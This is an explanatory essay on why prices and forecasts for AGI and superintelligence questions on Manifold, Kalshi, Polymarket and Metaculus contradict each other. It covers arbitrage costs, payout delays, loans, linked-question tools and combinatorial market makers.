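Manifold's AGI ladder and Kalshi's announcement contract both publicly showed prices in the wrong order, and any trader could have bet against them. Traders leave such gaps open when the profit is not worth what it takes to collect it, and for AGI questions the biggest obstacle is usually the wait for the questions to resolve.

### One trade from start to finish

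The small Manifold market *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* had a large gap. It defines a fast take-off as a superintelligence arriving and disrupting society, politics or the environment within six months of the first AGI. A system counts as AGI once experts generally agree that it does. Each answer has its own price, and nothing forces the prices to add up to 100%. In March 2025, "Before 2030" stood at 42% and "After 2030 / Never" at 76%, a total of 118% for two answers that can't both be true.

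An arbitrage trade would have gone like this:

1. The trader notices the total and reads the rules to check that at most one of the answers can resolve "yes".
2. They buy 100 "no" shares on "Before 2030" for Ṁ58 and 100 on "After 2030 / Never" for Ṁ24, which costs Ṁ82 at the quoted prices.
3. They hold both sets of shares until the market resolves.
4. At least one answer turns out to be false, so at least one set of shares pays Ṁ100.

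The profit is at least Ṁ18, or 22% of the cost. The market closes in 2032, so a trader who has to wait about seven years earns less than 3% a year.

The answers leave out 2030. A take-off in June 2030 is neither before 2030 nor after it, so on a literal reading both sets of shares would pay and the trader would collect Ṁ200. If the creator counts 2030 as part of "after 2030", the payout is the usual Ṁ100. The omission can only help this trader, but it could hurt someone making the opposite trade. If the two prices had added up to 90%, buying "yes" on both would have looked like a certain profit, but the buyer could have lost the whole stake if take-off came in 2030. A total above 100% is therefore incoherent for these two answers, but a total below 100% may just reflect the chance of a take-off in 2030.

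The payout could come before 2032. It should be clear by the start of 2030 whether "Before 2030" is true, and prompt resolution would raise the return to about 4% a year. But in a copy from February 2026, Manifold still showed prices of 1.3% for "Before 2025" and 1.2% for "Before 2026", although both deadlines had passed. Those prices are also in the wrong order, by 0.1 percentage points. A trader who corrected the first price by buying "no" and waiting until 2032 would earn about 0.2% a year.

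By then the two main prices were 20% and 84%, so the excess had shrunk from 18 points to 4. The same trade would have cost Ṁ96 and returned well under 1% a year. But a trader who had bought in March 2025 could have sold for roughly Ṁ96, a gain of 17% in eleven months. That gain was not guaranteed, because the gap could have widened instead.

Arbitrage probably wasn't the main reason the gap shrank. Buying "no" on both answers pushes both prices down, but "Before 2030" fell by 22 points while "After 2030 / Never" rose by 8. Traders in other Manifold markets also came to see early AGI as less likely over those months. Only four more people traded in this market, bringing the total to 20.

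### Thin markets and fees

The quoted prices hold only for a very small purchase. On Manifold, a formula raises the price of a share as people buy it. Suppose, for illustration, that each answer has a pool of shares that would contain 200 "yes" and 200 "no" at a price of 50%, and that the formula keeps the product of the two numbers constant. The trader then keeps buying "no" on both answers until the next pair of shares would bring no profit:

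| Price of a "no" share | Before 2030 | After 2030 / Never | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | Ṁ0.58 | Ṁ0.24 | Ṁ0.82 |
| Average paid | Ṁ0.63 | Ṁ0.28 | Ṁ0.91 |
| Last share | Ṁ0.68 | Ṁ0.32 | Ṁ1.00 |

The trader spends Ṁ81 on about 89 shares of each, for a profit of Ṁ8. The return is 10% instead of 22%, or 1.4% a year over seven years. A larger pool would allow a larger profit, but the pool size assumed here is about right if the Ṁ1,000 on the market's page is its liquidity and the five answers share it equally.

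Kalshi and Polymarket match buyers with sellers, so the cost of trading there is the difference between what buyers offer and what sellers ask. Brothers Judd Blog's *LEVELING UP OPEN INTELLIGENCE* (2026) quotes an essay by Andy Hall and a co-author, who find that in most political markets this difference exceeds 20% of the midpoint price. If the midpoint is 50 cents, a buyer pays at least 55. Two such purchases cost at least 10 cents more than they would at the midpoint, which cancels the profit from a ten-point inconsistency. They add that thin markets aren't necessarily less accurate. In the 2024 US election, PredictIt, which limited traders to $850 per contract, called 93% of outcomes correctly, against 67% for Polymarket.

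A trader also has to make two purchases, and the second price can move after the first goes through. Fees reduce the profit further, although Polymarket charged none on trades for much of its history. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) compares prices across platforms and reports that fees on venues such as Futuur were high enough to eliminate the profit from visible price differences.

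### Waiting for the money

A trader who locks up money for years gives up whatever else it could have earned. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, a second paper by Gebele and Matthes (2026), estimates how much Polymarket traders want in return. It examines contracts where one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week, and uses the highest prices to estimate how much of the gap between the price and a dollar compensated traders for waiting. For months, for example, traders could pay about 96 cents for "no" on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, for a return of 4.2%. The average required return was 3.1%, 4.4% or 6.9% a year, depending on how strictly the researchers defined near-certainty. Some of that may be compensation for real doubt about the outcome, so the figures are more likely to be too high than too low.

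A required return of r a year for T years makes a guaranteed 100 worth 100 ÷ (1 + r)^T today. Traders should therefore ignore any gap smaller than the difference between that and 100:

| Years until payout | Gap worth ignoring at 3% a year (points) | At 7% a year (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 13 |
| 5 | 14 | 29 |
| 7 | 19 | 38 |
| 10 | 26 | 49 |

By this standard, even the 18-point gap in the take-off market wasn't worth closing for someone who had to wait until 2032. The three-cent gap in Kalshi's contract on any company announcing AGI wasn't worth closing either, with a wait of about two years. So prices for distant AGI dates can stay badly incoherent even when every trader has noticed.

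The wait for payout also distorts single prices. If traders will pay only 97 cents for a "no" share that they are sure will pay a dollar in a year, the "yes" price is 3 cents, which implies a 3% probability even though nobody thinks the event will happen. Small probabilities of AGI by an early deadline may partly reflect this delay.

### When both sides of the trade can lose

Arbitrage between two markets is safe only if both will resolve the same way. Gebele and Matthes give the example of markets on New York's highest temperature, which Kalshi resolves using a weather station in Central Park and Polymarket using one at LaGuardia Airport. Even for markets that Gebele and Matthes judged equivalent, prices on different platforms typically stayed 2–4% apart after trading costs. A trader can't cancel a position on one platform against its opposite on another, so both stakes stay locked until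 resolution.

A difference in definitions could cancel the expected profit from betting on the take-off market. A fast take-off before 2030 requires superintelligence before 2030, but RemNi's ladder had superintelligence at only 24% in April 2025, while the take-off had been at 42% a few weeks earlier. Buying "no" on the take-off and "yes" on superintelligence would again have cost 82, for a profit of 18 if one bet won. But both bets would lose if the take-off market's creator accepted a system as superintelligent and RemNi didn't. Ignoring the chance that both bets win, an 18% chance of that mismatch would cancel the expected profit. An 18% chance seems plausible, since each creator decides what counts as superintelligence.

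The platform also has to stay in business until the payout. The US derivatives regulator took action against Polymarket in January 2022, and that August it withdrew the letter that had allowed PredictIt to operate. Kalshi was facing a New York lawsuit in October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Kalshi Sets Default Monthly Deposit Limit at $2,500 for Under-21 Traders* (2026). If a platform has a 2% chance each year of failing and losing its customers' money, a trade due to pay out in seven years has a 13% chance of never paying, which would offset most of the 18-point profit.

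In 2022, readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten discussed a Manifold market on whether Manifold itself would ever be worth $1 billion. One realised that if the company failed, people who had bet "no" would be right, but nobody would be left to resolve the market. Another participant, apparently from Manifold, called inaccuracy a "classic problem" of long-running markets because locking up money for ten years isn't worthwhile, and suggested loans as a solution.

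### Loans and interest

Manifold now offers such loans. Under the terms in its *New financial system* (January 2026), users can borrow up to 100% of their net worth, but no more than 10% of it a day and no more than 5% on any one market. The market must be listed, ranked and actively traded. Interest is 0.03% a day, or about 11% a year.

At that rate, borrowing doesn't help with a slow arbitrage. A trader who borrowed the full Ṁ82 for the take-off trade would owe more in interest after two years than the Ṁ18 profit. The profit could exceed the interest if the gap closed quickly, as it mostly did in this case, but then the trader is speculating on prices. A market with only 20 traders may also not qualify as active.

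Zero Expectation's *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* argues that paying interest on positions would work better than loans. A loan reduces the capital a bet ties up, whereas interest compensates the trader for the time it is tied up. A reply, *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026), points out that good bettors expect to earn more than the interest rate by betting elsewhere. Both points seem right. Interest of 4% would satisfy someone whose alternative is a savings account, but a bettor who can make 20% a year on short-term markets would still ignore a seven-year one.

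Kalshi pays interest on both cash and open positions. The rate was 4.05% when Kalshi announced the payments in *Great deal. Bad graphic design* and 3.50% on a Kalshi help page from March 2026, though it can change at any time. At 3.50%, the three-cent arbitrage on the AGI announcement contract would return almost 5% a year before fees, instead of 1.4%. But cash would earn the 3.50% anyway, and the extra 1.4% is a small reward for checking the rules and placing two orders, especially if only a few dollars' worth of shares are available at those prices.

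Polymarket pays 4% a year only on positions in selected long-running markets. Digital Money Box's *Polymarket Lures Bettors With Highest 4% Yield Amid Kalshi's Weekly Volume Surge* lists eligible markets on elections and national leaders, but none on AI. Gebele and Matthes suggest that such selective rewards could make prices in other markets worse. Traders can hold both "yes" and "no" in an eligible market and collect 4% at almost no risk, so they may want a higher return before putting money into a market without rewards.

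Borrowing may soon become easier on real-money platforms. Hoffman's *Kalshi to allow trading on borrowed funds* (2026) reports that Kalshi asked its regulator in September 2026 for permission to offer loans for trading. The plan excludes bets on sports, culture and "mentions" (bets on what somebody will say). Contracts on AGI announcements might fall close to the last category. PYMNTS's *Bitcoin-Backed Loans Add Debt to Leveraged Crypto Trading* (2026) describes prediction market operators moving into loans that let traders keep their cryptocurrency while they borrow. Like Manifold's loans, these loans will help only with trades that earn more than the interest.

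### Getting paid before the answer is known

A platform can also pay out the guaranteed part of a position early. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes, A, B and C, will happen. A "no" share on A plus a "no" share on B pays $1 if A or B happens and $2 if C does. A dollar plus a "yes" share on C is worth the same in each case, so Polymarket lets traders swap the two "no" shares for the dollar and the "yes" share immediately, though it doesn't offer the reverse swap.

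Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes compared the two directions in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (2026). In order books from April and May 2026, they found 2,098 episodes of profitable mispricing in the direction without a swap and 36 in the direction with one. In earlier trading records, they estimated that arbitrageurs had made $1.09 million through swaps and $32,000 from buying complete sets of shares to hold until resolution. This wasn't an experiment, so other differences between the two directions could also matter, but the size of the contrast suggests that early payment makes a big difference.

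A similar swap would let traders exchange the two "no" shares in the take-off market for Ṁ1 immediately, and somebody would probably have closed the 18-point gap within minutes. But the swap needs a complete set of outcomes, so the market's creator would first have to decide which outcome 2030 belongs to.

Kalshi's version, Collateral Return, releases money that a trader no longer needs to cover their positions. It applies to certain sets of mutually exclusive or "directional" contracts. If Kalshi's AGI date ladders qualify, a trader who buys "no" on the earlier date and "yes" on the later one could get most of the money back before 2028.

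### Measured arbitrage on Polymarket

*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) estimates how much traders made from arbitrage on Polymarket. It covers markets that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025, with 17,218 yes/no outcomes and 86 million recorded bids. To find completed trades, the paper groups each account's purchases and sales within roughly an hour and calculates the profit the combined position guaranteed.

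| Where the prices disagreed | Example | Estimated profit |
|---|---|---|
| Within one outcome | "Yes" and "no" together cost less than $1 | $10.6 million |
| Within one market | The "yes" prices of all candidates add up to more than $1 | $29.0 million |
| Between two markets | The election winner and the winning margin | $95,000 |

The total of almost $40 million probably far overstates riskless profit. Someone who buys "yes" at noon and "no" half an hour later may have profited from a price change in between, not from incoherent prices. The method also counts trades that leave unlikely outcomes uncovered. Gebele and colleagues found $291,424 for the same year. They required all the purchases to come within minutes or seconds of one another, and they excluded trades within a single outcome because Polymarket's "yes" and "no" orders are two views of the same order book. Their criteria exclude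 some real arbitrage, such as trades completed more slowly, so the true figure may lie between the two.

Bots seem to do much of this trading. The most successful account in the study by Saguillo and colleagues made $2.0 million from 4,049 transactions, and the top ten accounts made about a fifth of the total profit. Competition has since reduced the profit per swap. According to Gebele and colleagues, the median fell from about a dollar in the period to July 2024 to eight cents in early 2026.

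Bots react to prices quickly but have more difficulty identifying which markets are related. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model to look for pairs of election markets in which one answer limited the other. An automatic check of the model's answers left 374 pairs, of which only 13 survived a manual review. A bot trading on the automatic results would mostly have placed ordinary bets rather than arbitrage trades. Newer methods may be better, since Gebele and Matthes's system for matching markets across platforms wrongly accepted fewer than 2% of pairs.

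### Whether AGI markets are similar

AGI markets have little in common with the markets where traders made these profits. Most of the money came from politics, above all the 2024 US election, and from sports, where events resolve quickly and trading is heavy. In January 2026, sports made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Polymarket's contract on an OpenAI announcement had only $6 of trading on one day that April.

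Even in busy markets, the available liquidity limits arbitrage. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026), by Cheng, Yang and Zou, found this using order books from basketball markets. For the election pairs in the earlier study, the maximum profit from a single opportunity averaged around $100.

The contradictions between AGI questions are also mostly of the least profitable type. To profit from a contradiction in a date ladder, which has a separate AGI market for each year, or between a market on AGI and one on superintelligence, traders have to trade across markets. Such trades brought in about 0.25% of the estimated profits. Saguillo and colleagues compared only markets with the same topic and end date, so their search would have missed date ladders. Traders may have made uncounted profits on ladders, but a ladder on AGI in the 2030s is thinly traded and takes a long time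 to pay out, so it probably attracts few professionals. Platforms can avoid the problem by using a market maker that automatically keeps linked prices consistent.

### Scoring instead of trading

Metaculus has no prices to trade against, but a forecaster there can still benefit from noticing incoherence. Suppose the community makes the mistake from the Dutch book example, with general AI at 50% by the end of 2030 and superintelligence at 60%. A forecaster enters 55% for both. Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, so the sums of the logarithms for the two questions are:

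| By the end of 2030 | Community (50% and 60%) | Forecaster (55% and 55%) | Forecaster's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither exists | −1.609 | −1.597 | 0.012 |
| General AI only | −1.609 | −1.396 | 0.213 |
| Both exist | −1.204 | −1.196 | 0.008 |

Like an arbitrageur, the forecaster beats the community in every row without knowing which of its two numbers was wrong. But the forecaster can enter only one forecast on each question, while an arbitrageur can keep buying shares as long as the gap remains, narrowing it with each purchase. With about 1,900 forecasts on general AI, the newest one gets roughly 1% of the weight, so moving it from 50% to 55% raises an averaged community prediction by about 0.06 percentage points. Closing the gap would take dozens of people who noticed it and cared enough to respond.

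Metaculus has an advantage over markets on long-term questions. A forecast ties up no money, so forecasters have no reason to adjust a distant probability to compensate for the wait, and updating one may take only a minute. But the reward comes just as late as in a market, and a forecaster who corrects the gap question today may never see the score.

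## Platform tools that link questions

A platform doesn't have to wait for traders or forecasters to correct a contradiction. It can also design its questions so that nobody can enter one. Most of the tools that connect questions stop well short of that. This table ranks them from weakest to strongest:

| Tool | Contradictions it rules out | One that can still occur |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of related questions and question groups | None | AGI likelier before 2029 than before 2030 |
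| Question links | None | Superintelligence likelier than general AI by 2030 |
| Conditional pairs | None | Superintelligence at 60% overall but no more than 50% under either condition |
| A single date distribution | A later deadline less likely than an earlier one | Superintelligence likelier than general AI by 2030 |
| Sum-to-one markets | Totals other than 100% | A different price for the same event in another market |
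| Combinatorial markets | All contradictions among their own questions | Disagreement with questions elsewhere |

### Showing questions together

The simplest tool is a list of related forecasts. Metaculus shows one beside the question a user is reading, and each of RemNi's AGI markets on Manifold lists the prices of the others. These lists help only people who look at the other numbers and calculate whether they are consistent.

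A question group makes the comparison easier by keeping the questions on one page. Metaculus says forecasters can use a group "confident that they are keeping all of their predictions internally consistent", but nothing in the group checks this. Forecasters can answer some of the questions and skip the rest, and Metaculus scores each one separately. The FAQ recommends groups for date ladders, such as whether something will happen by 2025, by 2026 and by 2027, but a group lets forecasters give a later year a lower probability than an earlier one.

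The button for reaffirming forecasts in a group renews all of them at once. As a useful side effect, a forecaster keeps a similar place in the recency ranking on every question. In the earlier example, an optimist and a pessimist made superintelligence look likelier than general AI just by updating in different orders. That couldn't happen if both used this button, but it could if they edited one forecast at a time.

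Multiple-choice questions are stricter, because the answers have to add up to 100%. A question writer can use this to enforce an order between milestones. Suppose the options are:

- neither general AI nor superintelligence by the end of 2030;
- general AI only;
- both.

The probability of general AI is the combined probability of the last two options, and the probability of superintelligence is that of the last option alone. No forecast can therefore give superintelligence a higher probability than general AI. Metaculus already has a multiple-choice question about which of several AI scenarios will come first before 2050, so the format suits the subject. The drawback is that people who have a view on general AI but none on superintelligence must forecast both.

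### One distribution for all the dates

On a date question, forecasters can combine up to five bell-shaped curves, each with its own position, width and weight. Someone who thinks current methods have a 40% chance of producing general AI by about 2029, and that their failure would delay it until the 2040s, can use two curves and give the earlier one a weight of 40%. However they combine the curves, the cumulative probability never falls as the date gets later, so forecasters can't make the mistake traders made with the 2032 and 2033 deadlines on RemNi's ladder.

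The guarantee covers one question at a time, so a Metaculus forecaster can still predict earlier dates for superintelligence than for general AI.

It could avoid this by asking for the date of weak AGI, the months from then to general AI, and the months from general AI to superintelligence, with both ranges closed at zero so that nobody could enter a negative wait. The three answers could not contradict each other, because any date is compatible with any pair of waits. The present questions can conflict because they ask for the dates of weak and general AI and then for a wait that has to be consistent with both.

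This design would make the forecasts coherent but less informative. It would rule out general AI arriving before weak AGI, which the wording of the current questions permits. It would also leave the date of superintelligence unstated, and readers couldn't find its median by adding the other three medians.

### Conditional pairs

Conditional pairs let forecasters express the relationship between two events directly. Metaculus launched them in February 2023 to make such relationships clearer to people who use its forecasts, according to *Metaculus Introduces New 'Conditional Pair' Forecast Questions for Making Conditional Predictions* (christian, 2023). A user chooses two existing yes/no questions, a "parent" and a "child". Forecasters estimate how likely the child is to resolve "yes" if the parent resolves "yes", and how likely if the parent resolves "no". Once the parent resolves, Metaculus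 annuls the forecast whose condition turned out false, and it scores the other as usual when the child resolves.

Suppose the parent question is whether general AI will arrive by the end of 2030, and the child is whether superintelligence will arrive by the same date. The "no" half of the pair asks for the chance of superintelligence if nothing has met the general AI criteria by then. The answer should be close to zero, since only loopholes in the wording allow that outcome. But the forecaster from the earlier example, who gives general AI 50% and superintelligence 60%, would have to answer at least 20%, because the extra ten points must come from the half of futures without general AI. Few people would be comfortable with that answer, and having to enter it might lead them to recheck their other forecasts.

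Metaculus treats the parent, the child and the two conditional forecasts as four separate questions, and different people can answer each one. The FAQ doesn't mention any check that the forecasts are consistent. Software could easily calculate the child's probability from the other three numbers and show it beside the community's own figure, so forecasters would at least see when the four numbers are inconsistent.

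A few other limits matter for AGI:

- Both questions must be yes/no. The weak AGI and general AI questions ask for dates, and the gap question asks for a number of months, so none of them can be in a pair. Somebody would first have to create yes/no versions with deadlines.
- A forecast with an unlikely condition probably won't count. RemNi's ladder had AGI before 2027 at 3% in May 2026. At that price, Metaculus would annul a forecast about what follows from AGI before 2027 in 97% of futures, which leaves little reason to think hard about it.
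- There are too many possible pairs. Yes/no versions of the 33 questions in the *Five Years After AGI* series would make 528.

*Metaculus Launches Conditional Cup to Explore Linked Forecasts* describes a Metaculus tournament that added a new conditional pair every week. At that rate, covering the 528 pairs would take about ten years.

Even covering every pair of questions wouldn't determine the chance that three events all happen. If three events each have a 50% chance and each pair is independent, the chance of all three happening could be anywhere from 0% to 25%.

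### Question links

Metaculus introduced question links as an "experimental feature" in August 2025. Users can record on a question's page that another question bears on it. Links run from an upstream question to a downstream one and work with every question type except multiple choice, so they are the only Metaculus linking tool that can connect the AGI questions as they stand. For example, a user could link weak AGI to general AI, or general AI to world economic growth five years later.

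A link can record that news which brings general AI closer should also bring superintelligence closer. It doesn't limit the forecasts themselves, so it can't enforce the ordering condition that superintelligence by a given date is no more likely than general AI by that date. Suppose a forecaster puts general AI by 2030 at 50% and superintelligence by 2030 at 60%. After a breakthrough in robotics, the forecaster follows the link and raises general AI to 60% and superintelligence to 65%. Both forecasts have moved in the right direction, but superintelligence is still rated more likely than general AI.

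Logical relationships also work in both directions, although causal influence usually runs one way. If someone becomes convinced that superintelligence will exist by 2030, they also have to raise their probability of general AI by that date, even though superintelligence doesn't cause general AI. A user who links only from general AI to superintelligence leaves out this update.

Metaculus has tried to find out whether links are useful for forecasting. Hickman (2026), in *Announcing the Question Links Contest for Metaculus's Spring Cup, $5k Prize Pool*, invited people in one of its regular tournaments to build networks of them. From 6 February 2026, everyone who created at least one link would get a bot of their own. The contest was to work as follows:

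1. Participants link questions in the tournament to each other, or link outside questions to them. They can add and change links until the tournament ends.
2. Every bot has the same basic design, but each sees only its own participant's links.
3. The bots forecast every day on the tournament questions and on any outside questions linked to them.
4. When a bot changes its forecast on an upstream question, it takes the change into account on the questions downstream.
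5. Metaculus compares each bot's total score with that of a baseline bot that uses no links, and divides $5,000 according to the results.

On a question without links, a participant's bot gets the same score as the baseline, so any difference in the totals comes from linked questions. Hickman expected the results to be noisy. Even if links were useless, about half the bots should beat the baseline by luck, and with twenty bots the best might beat it by a wide margin. The average score across all the bots would be better evidence of whether links help than the winner's score.

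It isn't clear how the linked bots performed or whether anyone has linked the AGI questions. The tournament ends in spring, so it can't score forecasts about the 2030s, and an AGI question could be included only as an outside question linked to one that resolves sooner. The tournament also rewards accuracy, and a bot can be more accurate than the baseline even if its forecasts contradict one another. Even a good bot wouldn't correct the community prediction that readers see, because that prediction excludes bots by default.

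Links could still help a program find incoherent forecasts by showing which questions to compare. Identifying those questions on Polymarket was hard even for a language model. If users marked the relationships themselves, checking the numbers would be comparatively easy. Each link would need a label such as "cannot happen before" or "implies" to determine which test the program applies.

### Manifold's markets with several answers

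Manifold offers two kinds of market with several answers. It introduced Multiple Choice markets in 2023 and later added Set markets, which are the same except that they don't balance prices automatically, according to Eliza's *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025).

In a Multiple Choice market, exactly one answer can be right. Each answer has its own pool of shares, and the software trades between the pools to keep the probabilities summing to 100%. An arbitrageur would make the same trades, but the software makes them immediately and doesn't have to wait for a payout. If three answers stand at 50%, 30% and 20%, and somebody buys the first up to 60%, the other two must fall by a combined ten points.

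In a Set market, each answer's probability moves independently of the others. This suits questions where several answers can be true, such as the results of different sports games, but not questions where only one can be.

AGI markets use both systems, and their prices usually show which:

- AdamK's market has answers for AGI before 2027, before 2028 and so on. In October 2025, the six prices quoted earlier added up to 252%, so Manifold can't have been balancing them. It shouldn't, because AGI before 2027 makes all the later answers true as well.
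- The fast take-off market can't have been balanced either, since two of its prices added up to 118%.
- dreev's market, with its exact years, suits the balanced type and presumably uses it.
- RemNi's ladders use neither type, because each deadline is a separate yes/no market.

AdamK and RemNi could have avoided the risk of prices in the wrong order by asking for exact years, as dreev did. The probability of AGI before 2030 is then the sum of the prices for 2029 and every earlier year, and it can't be higher than the probability of AGI before 2031. Traders who want to bet on a deadline have to buy several answers instead of one, which is a small inconvenience.

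Balancing works only if the answers cover every possibility. The take-off market left out the year 2030. If Manifold had balanced the prices to add up to 100%, at least one would have been too high, because there was some chance that no answer was right. Adding an answer for "2030" or "other" would have solved the problem.

Both types of market are also hard to fix when they are thin. Users can pay to deepen a market, so that each trade moves the price less. In ordinary yes/no markets, Manifold adjusts its pricing formula to use the whole payment, but in markets with several answers it uses a fixed formula that wastes part of the payment on any answer not at 50%. In Eliza's example of a Multiple Choice market with prices of 80%, 10% and 10%, adding Ṁ1,000 raises the value of the pools by only Ṁ377, and the rest is lost. In a Set market, the waste on an answer at 19%, like AdamK's for AGI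 before 2027, would be about 62%. AGI markets tend to have many answers far from 50%, so anyone who wants to steady their prices has to pay a lot for a small effect. This was true in October 2025, but Manifold may have changed the formula since.

Prices within one market can be fully coherent and still conflict with prices in related markets. Since November 2025, RemNi's markets have resolved partly according to dreev's, but a purchase in one user's market still doesn't change the price in the other's.

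### A market over every combination

A combinatorial market sets a price for every possible combination of answers and calculates all other prices from those, instead of pricing each question separately. The usual pricing formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in the early 2000s.

Under this rule, traders buy from and sell to an automatic market maker. Let q_i be the number of shares it has sold on combination i, where each share pays 1 if that combination happens. The market maker keeps track of a single quantity:

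C(q) = b log Σ exp(q_i/b)

A trade costs the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The price of combination i is exp(q_i/b) divided by the sum of the same expression over all combinations, so the prices always add up to 100%. The constant b sets how deep the market is. If b doubles, traders must buy twice as many shares to move a price by the same amount.

The three combinations of general AI and superintelligence by the end of 2030 are enough to show how this works. The market starts at 50% for neither, 30% for general AI only and 20% for both. Each of the other columns shows the prices after a single trade from that starting point:

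| By the end of 2030 | Start | Buy superintelligence up to 30% | Buy general AI up to 60% | Bet on superintelligence if general AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 43.75% | 40% | 50% |
| General AI only | 30% | 26.25% | 36% | 20% |
| Both | 20% | 30% | 24% | 30% |
| **General AI (total)** | **50%** | **56.25%** | **60%** | **50%** |
| **Superintelligence** | **20%** | **30%** | **24%** | **30%** |
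| **Superintelligence, if general AI arrives** | **40%** | **53.3%** | **40%** | **60%** |

A trader who buys superintelligence until its price rises ten points also raises the price of general AI by more than six points, without placing an order on it. The formula takes the ten points from the other two combinations in proportion to their prices, so "neither" loses more than "general AI only". With b = 100, the trader buys about 54 shares for 13.4, gaining 40.5 if superintelligence arrives and losing the 13.4 if it doesn't.

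These amounts are 100 times the change in the logarithm of the market's probability of the outcome. Metaculus bases its scores on the same logarithm. A trader in this market is in effect paid for improving on the previous person's forecast, hence the "scoring rule" in the name.

A trader buys general AI by buying equal numbers of shares in "general AI only" and "both". This raises the probability of superintelligence from 20% to 24%, because the purchase makes "both" more likely. The probability of superintelligence if general AI arrives stays at 40%.

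The last column suits traders who have no opinion on when general AI will arrive but expect superintelligence to follow quickly. They buy about 41 shares in "both" and sell the same number in "general AI only". The trade costs nothing at the start, although traders would have to deposit enough to cover the possible loss. They win about 41 if both arrive, lose about 41 if only general AI does, and break even if neither does. The trade has the same effect as a conditional pair, except that the other prices adjust to match.

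No column has a higher probability for superintelligence than for general AI, and no trade could produce one, because every share in superintelligence is also a share in general AI. Different crowds no longer produce contradictory forecasts either, because optimists who trade only superintelligence and pessimists who trade only general AI are still changing the same set of probabilities. The forecasts might be a poor summary of what either group believes, but they will always come from one joint distribution.

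### Why nobody prices everything together

The difficulty is that each additional yes/no question doubles the number of possible combinations of answers. If all 33 questions in the *Five Years After AGI* series were yes/no, there would be 2^33, or about 8.6 billion, combinations. The market maker may need to add up a term for each combination to quote a single price.

The subsidy isn't the obstacle, because the market maker's maximum loss grows only in proportion to the number of questions if all the combinations start at the same price. That loss is b times the natural logarithm of the number of combinations. With n yes/no questions there are 2^n combinations, so the maximum loss is b × n × ln 2, or about 69 per question when b = 100.

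The calculation is easy for the milestones alone, too. RemNi's ten deadlines from 2027 to 2036 divide the future into 11 periods. Weak AGI, general AI and superintelligence could each arrive in any of them, so there are 1,331 combinations even if the milestones can come in any order. Any laptop could keep the milestone prices coherent, so computing power doesn't explain why the platforms leave their main AGI questions unconnected. Adding the 33 consequences would raise the number of combinations to more than 11 trillion.

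In *A Tractable Combinatorial Market Maker Using Constraint Generation*, Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock describe a market maker that is a compromise between the industry's usual practice of treating related questions as independent and a full combinatorial market. It runs small markets that are easy to price and adds rules that connect them. After each trade, the software looks for rules that the new prices break and trades between the small markets until the prices satisfy those rules again. It doesn't have to list every rule in advance.

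An AGI market of this kind would include the rule that superintelligence can't cost more than general AI for the same deadline. Suppose general AI stands at 50% and a trader buys superintelligence until its price reaches 60%. The software then sells superintelligence and buys general AI until the two prices are equal, at about 55% if the markets are equally deep. But if the trader raises superintelligence from 20% to 30%, no rule is broken and general AI stays at 50%. The full combinatorial market would have moved general AI to 56.25%. The compromise prevents the contradictions its rules cover, but it passes on less of what a trader knows. Dudík and colleagues claim only that their method carries "some information" between related questions.

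Christian Kroer, Dudík, Lahaie and another colleague developed a stricter method that removes every opportunity for arbitrage, not just those covered by a chosen list of rules. It uses integer programming, which finds the best combination of yes/no choices without trying them all. They tested it on bets about the 2010 American college basketball tournament, whose 63 games have 2^63, or about nine quintillion, possible sets of results. The calculation could take far too long in the worst case, but it was manageable on real bets. An AGI market with a few dozen questions would have fewer combinations, although a basketball tournament has an orderly structure that makes its logic easy to write down.

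### DAGGRE and SciCast

Two research projects ran public markets of linked questions. DAGGRE, based at George Mason University, covered world politics from 2011 to 2013 as part of a forecasting programme funded by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Its successor SciCast covered science and technology and closed in 2015. Hanson worked on both, and both used his scoring rule.

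A Bayesian network, a diagram of which questions directly affect which others, kept the calculation manageable. For each question, the market stores probabilities only for the possible answers to the questions that directly affect it. If each of the 33 AGI consequences depended only on when general AI arrived, the network would need 11 numbers for each, or 363 in all, plus 1,331 for the milestones, for a total of 1,694 instead of 11 trillion. A forecaster could change a question's probability, either outright or assuming a particular answer to another question, and the software would update every connected question.

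The calculation is smaller because it assumes that questions without a link affect each other only through the questions between them. In this simple network, once the date of general AI is known, learning that the economy is growing rapidly would not change the forecast for employment. That is surely wrong, since an economy growing at 20% a year because of AI probably employs fewer people. A link from growth to employment would fix this, but employment would then need 22 numbers instead of 11. With enough such links, the calculation becomes as large as before. So the dense networks that Metaculus asked for in its contest could be unworkable in a market that calculates exact prices, though they cause no difficulty for bots that use links as hints.

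Someone also has to decide which combinations are possible. The three-way example leaves out superintelligence without general AI, which the loopholes in Metaculus's wording allow. If that happened, none of the three combinations would be true and the market would have no correct way to pay out. Adding it as a fourth combination fixes this, and its price would show how likely traders think the loopholes are to produce that outcome.

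## Question wording, moderators and resolution

Even a market that prices every combination of outcomes needs someone to write the criteria for general AI, clarify them while people are forecasting, and declare the result. When different people perform these tasks for linked questions, the results can contradict each other even if the forecasts were consistent.

### Who holds the three powers

On Metaculus, any logged-in user can propose a question, and moderators choose which proposals to publish. Under its *FAQ*, authors can edit a question until it passes review, moderators can edit it until forecasting begins, and administrators can edit it at any time. Only administrators can declare the result. They may clarify an open question, but they must consider whether the change is unfair to people who have already forecast. A clarification is easiest to justify soon after a question opens,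 or when its criteria conflict.

On Manifold, a market's creator usually holds all three powers. In the comments on the market *In what year will we have AGI?*, people were still working out the criteria while others traded. They had already dropped robotics from the criteria, and one commenter wanted the remaining ones to be stricter than the test under discussion. Another pointed out that an AI might be able to pass a test that nobody gives it that year. Moderators can also intervene, as one did by making dreev's market the baseline for RemNi's.

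Kalshi and Polymarket write and clarify their own rules. Kalshi also decides its own results, while Polymarket has generally left disputed results to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA.

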